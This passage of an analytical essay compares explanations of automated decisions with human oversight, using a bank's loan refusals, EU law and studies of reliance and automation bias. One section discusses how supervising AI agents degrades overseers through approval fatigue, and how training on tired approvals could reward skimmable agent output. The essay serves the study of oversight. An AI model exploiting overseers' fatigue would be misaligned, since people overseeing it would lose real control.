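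Now suppose the model refuses 400 applicants in an eight-hour day and the officer has to check them all. If he takes no breaks, he has 72 seconds for each. Epistemic access fails first, because in that time he can read the main figures on a form but can't compare the payslips with the declared income or call the branch. Self-control probably fails in the afternoon, when he is too tired to concentrate.

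He still formally has causal power, but it may be of little use. If each override takes ten minutes of paperwork, 20 overrides take 200 minutes and leave him about 44 seconds for each of the other 380 files, so every correction reduces his chance of finding the next error. His intentions may remain good, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must report an override may avoid overriding when they can't think of a good way to justify it.

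Some refusals are so clear that 72 seconds is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough in a given setting, so their conditions are better for finding weaknesses in an arrangement than for certifying that it works.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by a language model, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI was likely to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. These are the participants' own impressions, but they suggest that checking everything is a poor plan even for people who know the subject.

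### Two European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux object that an officer who signs whatever the model produces could be enough to satisfy its wording.

Lenders can't be sure that having an officer sign a credit refusal will satisfy the courts. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If so, the officer may be signing after the decision has been made.

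Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a more demanding standard for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the version that Sterz and colleagues analysed, which Parliament had approved shortly before final adoption, the overseer must be able to

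- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

The five items map fairly well onto the four conditions. Understanding and interpretation belong to epistemic access, while overriding and stopping need causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the Act regulates conduct rather than motives. Article 26 adds that the deployer (the organisation using the system) must ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of the five items sets a minimum time per case, so a court would have to decide whether 72 seconds is compatible with the word "effectively".

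Baum and Laux conclude that well-run oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require. That is plausible where the alternative is an officer who signs 400 letters a day. However, on the usual reading of Article 22, a person takes part in the applicant's case, whereas an overseer under Article 14 might never open the file.

The bank doesn't have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses including credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for these uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August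 2028, as CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports.

### How oversight fails

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories based on factors such as age, education and work history. The category affected how much support they got. Advisers were allowed to override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they were hardly able to do so in practice. They had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the system presented its results in ways that made them hard for advisers to assess in individual cases. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

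An adviser whose manager prohibited overrides lacked causal power, even if the rules allowed them. Advisers who could override the algorithm often lacked the time and information to know when they should. The European Data Protection Supervisor doesn't report how often advisers overrode it, so the case is better evidence of the obstacles than of how much harm they did.

Human oversight requires overseers whose intentions fit their role, and Australia's Robodebt scheme did not meet this condition. The scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

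Even overseers with time and authority may agree with a system too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence and thinking carefully. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected.

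This tendency is hard to train away because it is partly reasonable. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, since people have good reason to focus on other things. If 4 of the 400 refusals are wrong, an officer who always agrees with the model will be right in 99% of cases but will have corrected none of the errors.

Bainbridge argued that when a computer makes decisions better or faster than the operator, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. He can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this an "impossible task".

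Her argument is strongest where the operator has only the same information as the computer. A loan officer can sometimes find out more. He can notice that someone seems to have entered a monthly salary as a yearly one, and check with a phone call, even if he is no better than the model at predicting defaults. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which human operators caught a system's errors. Still, the officer needs time for the phone call and has to remember what a normal application looks like.

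Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose this kind of skill when they supervise AI agents. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out the steps of a task, such as editing files or making payments, without instructions for each one. It may ask for approval so often that its user stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. It also produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. For example, some experienced software developers assume an agent will follow its plan.

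Meanwhile these users get less practice at the work itself, and newcomers may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that this could make the agents worse too. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will reward agents for that kind of output.

A loss of skill among overseers of AI agents is plausible, particularly given what Bainbridge observed in older kinds of automation, but nobody yet knows how large it is. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people who use AI, not people who supervise it. One study, for example, measured brain connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns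 results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, and keeping track of a plan as it unfolds is much harder. This explains why adapting may be difficult, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Skilled overseers would also struggle with an agent's speed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks, which undo a system's actions, may not work well for agents, and that some actions are irreversible. It adds that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own.

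### Checking less, and checking the system

If nobody can check every decision properly, an organisation can divide the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It describes at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look for patterns across many cases and have the system retrained or redesigned. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

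At the bank, the officer might reverse the decision to refuse the applicant, an analyst reviews three months of refusals, and a compliance officer can order changes to the model. The analyst is most likely to discover that the model relies on the branch code, because that field doesn't stand out in a single file.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the number of files reviewed does not by itself show that oversight is effective. They also found that adding overseers can weaken oversight. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they saw a risk that neither would feel responsible.

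Sampling gives the officer more time for each file. If he checked 40 of the day's 400 refusals, chosen at random, he would have 12 minutes for each. But if 4 of the 400 are again wrong, there is about a 65% chance that his sample contains none of them. Over 20 working days he would come across about 8 of the 80 wrong refusals, which might be enough to reveal a common cause. The other 72 applicants would stay refused unless the bank then rechecked the old files.

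A program can also select which files a person reviews. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and for certain tasks this has made the joint decisions more accurate. In the loan case, the officer would see only the applicants for whom the set included both approval and refusal. This saves a lot of time, but he would never see the applicants for whom the set wrongly contained only refusal, so the bank would still need him to review some files chosen at random.

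The bank could test whether the officer is still paying attention by planting known errors in the system's output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest such tests, with a break, a change of task or retraining for overseers who miss the errors. They also suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and record their own view before they see the system's. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could turn the results into a performance target.

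For systems too fast to supervise, people can set limits in advance, as a driver does when she adjusts her car's emergency braking. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. The bank could forbid the model to refuse anyone whose declared income conflicts with their records, and send those cases to the officer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose specifying which actions an agent may take without approval, so that it interrupts its user only for decisions that need human judgement.

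Such limits work at any speed and don't depend on anyone staying alert, but they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand. Developers build agents to be flexible, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything an agent might do. People therefore have to keep reviewing what the system has done and revising the limits. Baum and Laux include this in their definition, counting a limit as design rather than human involvement if nobody can revisit it while the system is in use.

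## What explanation and oversight can each do without the other

A bank could set up every kind of oversight described so far without explaining any of its refusals, or it could explain all of them without letting anyone change one. The table compares what the bank would get in each case.

| | Explanation | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Information about an output | An intervention: someone approves, changes or stops a decision |
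| When it acts | Usually after the output, sometimes years after | Before the decision takes effect, or while someone can still undo it |
| Who must be present | Nobody, until someone wants to read it | A person with the time, knowledge and authority to intervene |
| How its cost grows | Computer time for each decision, plus reading time for each explanation that somebody reads | Staff time for each decision that somebody checks |
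| How it fails | It is inaccurate, it answers a different question, or nobody reads it | The overseer is late, tired, powerless or too ready to agree |

A large part of the appeal of explanations is that generating them takes little staff time. Suppose LIME needs to run the model 5,000 times to explain each refusal. A day's 400 refusals then need two million runs, which an ordinary computer can finish overnight if the model is small. Having an officer spend 12 minutes on each refusal would take 80 hours, so the bank would need ten officers. But reading all 400 explanations, at two minutes each, would still take one officer more than 13 hours.

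### Both, either or neither

MYCIN's users had both. The program printed the rules it had used, and the physician decided whether to follow its advice.

A credit card company can explain its decisions without human oversight. Its software can decline an application and print a letter with the main reasons, such as high balances on other cards, without an employee looking at the file.

A test car with a safety driver has oversight without explanation. The driver can see a pedestrian and brake without knowing anything about the car's software. But the driver has to be watching the road, and an explanation of the car's steering would not make an inattentive driver look up. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her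 phone, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention.

A customer known in court papers as CK had neither an explanation nor human oversight when an Austrian mobile operator refused her a contract worth ten euros a month. The operator refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that an Austrian court found the firm had not given her the information about the assessment that the GDPR requires. The right she relied on concerns decisions that a computer makes without human involvement.

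Some systems need neither explanation nor human oversight. If a music service recommends a bad song, for example, the listener loses only a few seconds. The difficult cases are those where an organisation has one and claims it doesn't need the other.

### A full explanation and no stop button

The argument that a well-explained system needs no overseer assumes that explanations reveal errors, that someone reads them in time, and that this reader can act.

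Even a complete, correct and timely explanation can fail to prevent harm if nobody can stop the system. For example, a factory press might be designed to close whenever a sensor reports that the space below is empty. Everyone in the factory knows this rule, and a screen displays the sensor's reading. If dust covers the sensor and the press starts to close slowly on a worker's sleeve, a colleague who reads the screen can understand exactly what has gone wrong but can't stop the press, because the manufacturer didn't fit a stop button.

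In 2020, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades in line with their school's past results, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. It is easy to understand how a school's history could pull down a student's grade, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

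The first premise also has problems, because an explanation often doesn't reveal whether a decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define a mistake by the decision maker's own standards. Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above some minimum, τ. The rule it would like to follow is

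approve if p(x) > τ

where x stands for the true facts about the applicant and p(x) is the actual chance that someone with those facts repays. The bank knows neither for certain. The rule it does follow is

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the information in its files and p̂ is the model's estimate. A refusal is mistaken if the first rule would have approved the applicant. This can happen because the model estimates badly or because the file is wrong.

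LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations describe how the model p̂ behaves at or around its input x̃. To recognise a mistake, the reader has to know something about the true p or x from another source.

Applicants often know something about the data used to assess them. If the bank's letter blames low income and the applicant earns a good salary, she will suspect that someone entered it wrongly. But a counterfactual explanation might mention only her debt, and then she would have no reason to ask about her salary. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. The bank could instead show her the file so that she can check it for errors.

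It is harder to know anything about the true probabilities, p, so people rely on rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems backwards, so she concludes that the model is wrong. Suppose the model put her chance of repaying £10,000 at 60% and her chance of repaying £12,000 at 62%. If larger loans are harder to repay, at least one of these estimates must be wrong. But that doesn't show that the decision was wrong. If the true figures are 65% and 61% and the bank requires 80%, it was still right to refuse her.

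Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should make a bank reverse a refusal. The bank can't get any of them by running SHAP on the applicant's form. The first is that the file contains a false value and the correct one would have led to approval. The second is evidence that the model left out and that would have overruled the rest, such as a guarantee from a wealthy parent. The third is predictive multiplicity, where other models with equally good support would have given a different answer. If the bank trained ten equally accurate models and five of them would approve the applicant, her refusal depends on which one it happened to install. The bank does have to choose some model, and there will always be borderline applicants, but that isn't a good reason to refuse this one.

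The European Data Protection Supervisor also argues that explanation tools tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases but may not reveal that it is unfit for an unusual one, which is when human oversight matters most.

The way LIME works supports this objection. Suppose an applicant earns her whole year's income in three months of fishing, and the bank's old records contain nobody like her. LIME will alter her form, record the model's outputs and return a short list of weights, just as it would for a clerk with a monthly salary. Those weights don't measure how much she differs from the people in the training data. Engineers have separate methods for this, called out-of-distribution detection, and Huang and Grote cite researchers who consider them more efficient than explanations for handling these failures.

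The Supervisor's own example is less direct. It describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. This suggests that an explanation can make bad advice more convincing, which is a somewhat different worry. The objection also doesn't apply to faults that affect routine cases. LIME was quite good at exposing the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" because that word appeared in so many posts.

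The remaining assumption is that someone reads the explanation in time to act on it. This is often possible with loans, since a bank can reverse a refusal days later, but not when a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

If all three premises hold, someone reads the explanations as they arrive, can recognise a bad decision and can stop it. By Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose job is to do this is an overseer. The argument's premises therefore require an overseer, even though its conclusion is that explanations make one unnecessary.

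If a model is readable and its task rarely changes, people can check its rules thoroughly in advance, so nobody needs to watch each decision. Payroll software calculates tax this way. Someone still has to update it when tax law changes and correct mistyped salaries, but that is much less work than approving every payslip.

### Explanations with nobody in the loop

Engineers use explanations for debugging, often before a model has any users, as with the discovery made about the newsgroup classifier using LIME. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes a fault that engineers hardly needed an explanation tool to understand. Tesla's driving software misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, and the moon's shape and colour make the cause obvious. Buijsman expects explanations to help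 more with subtle mistakes, but he admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can often do little about a known fault except retrain the model on different data.

Explanations are also useful for later audits. If the bank stores one with each refusal, an analyst can look back over a year and count how often the branch code was among the most important features. Auditors don't always need them. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose argument Buijsman reports, points out that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias. A table of refusals by ethnic group would reveal a disparity without the bank having to explain any decision. The bank would still have to find the cause, though, and the stored explanations might point to the branch code.

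The applicant can use an explanation too. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Recourse doesn't require an employee. The applicant learns that she would have qualified with less debt, pays some off and reapplies, and the model approves her.

However, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that she will probably expect the advice to hold even if she is two years older when she reapplies. It may not hold if the model treats age in a complicated way, or if the bank has replaced the model. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened on the day of the refusal, so she can rely on it later only if the bank promises to honour it.

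An applicant needs a person or a procedure at the bank that can reverse the original refusal. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants test their own changes on the model a limited number of times. An applicant who suspected a typing error could enter her real salary and see whether the answer changed. This would give her much better evidence than a single counterfactual that the bank chose, but someone would still have to correct the file.

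### Legal rights to an explanation

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Lenders typically send a list of up to four reasons, which software can select and print.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said in circulars that lenders can't avoid this duty by claiming that their models are too complex to explain. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute, so lenders with opaque models are still not exempt. A broader Colorado law, re-enacted in May 2026, will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

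Even an accurate list of main reasons may leave the applicant unsure whether she has to fix one problem or both, as the Shapley values for the two loan models do.

European lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled this on 27 February 2025, in CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm or an account of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be intelligible to her.

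The Court added that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Court's stated purpose was to enable people to understand and challenge automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person subject to a permitted automated decision can generally demand human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. In European data protection law, the explanation is meant to help her argue her case to someone who can change the result.

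Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the organisation using certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Unlike the right in CK's case, it also covers decisions that an officer makes with a model's help, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer approve the model's decision. But Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, and she needs another rule to get the decision reviewed.

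The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask for both a clear explanation and human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. However, SmarterArticles warns that companies may satisfy such rules with explanations that are technically correct but almost useless to the people who receive them.

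### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a decision. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

According to UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, when participants received an explanation, their confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. The researchers attribute the gain in trust to a sense that the procedure was fair and, above all, to feeling respected.

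These results are not evidence of better decisions. The participants were judging an imagined ruling, and trust in a ruling doesn't measure whether it is correct. The general explanation of the AI also reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one. A general explanation gives people no information about whether the court got their own case right, so those who received it can't have been less inclined to appeal because they had checked the court's reasoning and found it sound.

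Fewer appeals would be good if the people who gave up had received correct rulings. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 50 of them wrong. Half the losing parties appeal, and the appeal court corrects every wrong ruling it hears, so 25 wrong rulings stand. If explanations persuade one in five of those who would have appealed to accept the result, whether or not it is right, 30 wrong rulings stand. The appeal court benefits by avoiding 95 pointless appeals, but five more people are left with wrong rulings.

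A better test would give some participants a correct ruling and others a wrong one. If explanations reduced participants' intention to appeal correct rulings but not wrong ones, they would be helping people tell the two apart.

Courts that use AI would need appeals to catch a new kind of error. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis found that an AI judge can "be talked into a verdict", "sometimes to a striking degree", according to the Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). Courts also can't count on explanations having the same effect everywhere. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found that transparency affects how people see AI decisions in more complicated ways than earlier research had suggested.

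### The case for accuracy alone

The converse argument is that a reliable system with an overseer needs no explanation. It is strongest in medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that when causes are poorly understood, doctors shouldn't prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. Suppose that out of 100 patients with a disease, an opaque system detects 95 and an explainable one detects 85, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the explainable system can explain its results better, but ten more patients go undiagnosed. London also thinks it is unfair to demand explanations from AI that doctors often can't give for their own decisions.

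Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related argument in 2021, which they call computational reliabilism. On their view, a doctor is justified in trusting an AI system's chemotherapy dose if the system reliably gives trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow how it calculates them. They hold that reliability requires more than a high test score, because experts must also have grounds to think that the system's output is a suitable basis for the decision. For example, a program that predicted criminality from faces would fail this standard however well it scored, since experts don't regard facial structure as a sign of criminality.

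Hospitals may not always have to make London's choice between accuracy and explainability, since Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two. London's argument has little force if a readable system performs just as well. Where an opaque system is more accurate, though, patients have a strong reason to want it.

The argument also depends on people being able to measure reliability. In cancer screening, they often can, because further tests and later diagnoses reveal many of the system's mistakes. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank's model could be wrong about thousands of them without lowering its measured accuracy. The case for doing without explanations is therefore much weaker for refused loans than for mammograms.

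An overseer also has to know what the system does, even if nobody explains its individual outputs. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system that adjusted the stabilizer automatically, and expected pilots to handle situations that required judgement. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, limited transparency and poor training left pilots struggling to override the system in emergencies, which contributed to two fatal crashes. Clancey may still be right that an explanation module wouldn't have helped. The pilots needed to know before take-off what the system could do and how to stop it, and training could have taught them that.

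Buijsman replies to London and to Durán and Jongsma by arguing from outcomes, as they do. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the final decision, so the accuracy of the decision can differ from that of the system. A doctor may ignore good advice or accept bad advice, and experiments have found both. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help by making an output easier to check.

His evidence for this is mixed. He concedes that in most experiments, feature scores and counterfactuals did little to improve people's decisions, but answers that they also failed to help people predict what the model would do, so participants never gained the understanding an explanation is supposed to provide. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves his claim about better explanations supported by only a few studies. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice despite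 these difficulties, the argument from outcomes favours using it.

His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant who sees her file can contest a wrong salary, but she has to know the model's reasoning to contest that. The bank loses out too, because it is less likely to remove the branch code if no applicant knows to complain about it.

Buijsman's other reply is that procedure can matter apart from outcomes. Many people think they are entitled to a hearing before a court convicts them, even if the hearing wouldn't change the verdict. Several philosophers similarly argue that people subject to algorithmic decisions should be able to speak up for their own interests, plan their lives around known rules and hold those in power to account. This won't persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, but London's argument depends on the assumption that outcomes are what matters,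 and that assumption needs defending when a bank or a court has power over someone's life.

Some of these aims don't require explanations of individual decisions. A bank could publish what its model is for, how accurate it is, how it treats different groups and how often officers overrule it. An applicant could use this information to object to the model in general, but it would give her little to say about her own refusal.

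### Giving the model a different job

Current methods often can't provide the explanations Buijsman wants, but he doesn't conclude that hospitals and banks should stop using opaque models. He argues that people need to explain the final decision, and an organisation can arrange its work so that they can do this without explaining the model.

One example is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor orders tests, reads the results and makes the diagnosis. She can then explain the diagnosis entirely in terms of those results.

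In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The remaining radiologist and the system examined the images independently, so she didn't see its answer before making her own judgement. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient went for further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers.

Buijsman's third example comes from a health insurer whose model scores each claim. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically and checks a selection of them later. It sends the others to an employee, who decides without any help from the model. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the employee who rejected it. The insurer doesn't need to explain the automatic decisions to claimants, because it paid their claims.

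These arrangements make oversight easier because the person has her own task instead of checking the model's answers. But the model can still influence her. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, the doctor may never order it, and her explanation of the diagnosis will not mention it. The insurer's employee also knows that the model did not approve any of the claims she reviews, which could make her suspicious of honest people. Buijsman reports that the insurer does eventually pay a sizeable share of these claims, so the employees are evidently not just rejecting whatever the model did not approve.

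The bank could copy the insurer by having its own model approve the strongest applications and officers decide the others without seeing a score. A refused applicant could then ask the officer why and provide new information. But if 400 applications a day still needed an officer's decision, at 12 minutes each, the bank would have to employ the ten officers it had hoped to do without.

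## How explanations affect the people who work with a model

If the bank can't afford ten officers, it can keep one and show him the model's recommendation, with an explanation, before he makes the final decision on each application. The bank hopes that the officer and the model together will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, and explanations have helped less often than one might expect.

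### What the officer needs

To work well with the model, the officer has to be able to predict roughly what it will recommend, so that he notices when a recommendation is unusual. He also has to recognize when a recommendation is wrong. When he can't tell, he has to know whether he or the model is more likely to be right.

An explanation that helps someone predict a model may not change what they decide. David Martens and colleagues, for example, had a language model turn SHAP scores into short stories. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who read the stories tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw scores, but were no more or less likely to agree with the model.

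Researchers often ask people how much they trust a model, but people can trust a bad model. Alon Jacovi and colleagues suggested in 2021 that trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the bank swapped its model for a much worse one without telling the officer. The officer's trust was warranted if it fell as the recommendations got worse, but not if it stayed the same because the new model's explanations read just as well.

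By the usual definition, a loan officer relies on a model appropriately if he follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply this standard at the time of the decision. Suppose two applicants submit identical forms and the model recommends a loan for both, but one repays and the other defaults. The usual definition implies that the officer should have followed the model only for the applicant who repaid, although he had no way to tell the two cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the model or their own judgement, whichever they can expect to do better. This is a fairer way to judge an officer, but the usual definition is easier to use in experiments because researchers know the right answers and can count how often people rely on the model correctly.

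### When a person improves on the model

Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let a be the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and let r be the person's error recovery, the share of its wrong answers for which the person gives the right one instead. Then

joint accuracy = pa + (1 − p)r

The model alone would score p. The person improves on it only if

(1 − p)r > p(1 − a)

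The left side counts the errors the person corrects, and the right side counts the right answers the person spoils.

The second count is easy to forget. In the earlier example, the bank's model refused 400 applicants a day and 4 of the refusals were wrong. If the officer finds all four errors but also overturns four of the 396 refusals that were right, he has added nothing to the model's accuracy. The better the model, the fewer good recommendations he can afford to reject. (Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant and a wrong approval mostly hurts the bank.)

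When a task has more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one isn't enough to correct it. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 classes with a model that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the model is right, so a is 1. Working alone, Avery gets 80% of pictures right and Blake gets 50%. With the model, Avery scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. They rely on the model equally well, so the difference comes entirely from how well they sort pictures themselves.

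How often people follow a model is also a poor measure of whether they follow it in the right cases. Suppose the officer and the model disagree about 100 files, and the model is right about 70 of them. An officer who sides with the model on exactly those 70 gets every file right. An officer who sides with it on 70 files picked at random will get about 49 of those right, plus about 9 of the 30 where he keeps his own answer. His total of about 58 is worse than the 70 he would have got by always siding with the model.

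In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then measure how far the person's results fall short of an ideally rational decision-maker's, and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both officers in the example have a reliance level of 70%, which happens to be ideal, so the random officer's whole shortfall is discrimination loss. An explanation that only makes him agree more often could raise his accuracy to the model's. To do better than the model, he needs help telling its good advice from its bad advice.

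### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both a and r. In one experiment, 80 university students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. In another, 100 students worked on visual puzzles that asked for the missing panel of a pattern, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a network built for such puzzles, or a mixture of the two. Each condition had 20 students, and each student got ten questions. The researchers picked the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four, so p was 0.6.

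| Task and support | Right answers accepted (a) | Error recovery (r) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, with the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, with a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Puzzles, with the model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
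| Puzzles, with a probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

For logic questions with the model's explanation, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. Out of 100 such questions, students changed about 6 of the model's 60 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 19 of its 40 wrong answers. Out of 100 visual puzzles with the model's explanation, they changed about 9 right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 6 errors, so their accuracy was slightly below the model's own 60%.

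The logic result is one of the better ones in this literature. The model's explanations had a large, statistically significant advantage over the other three kinds of support. The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a copying error. Cohen and colleagues didn't test students without the model on these questions, so they can't strictly show that students with the model did better than students alone. But students who saw only the answer scored just 48.5%, and it would be surprising if they had reached 72.5% with no help.

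The puzzle results support much weaker conclusions. Students with any kind of AI support did far better than those without it, who scored 24.6%, but the four kinds of support did not differ significantly in accuracy, acceptance of right answers or error recovery. With 20 people per condition, the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% could be due to chance.

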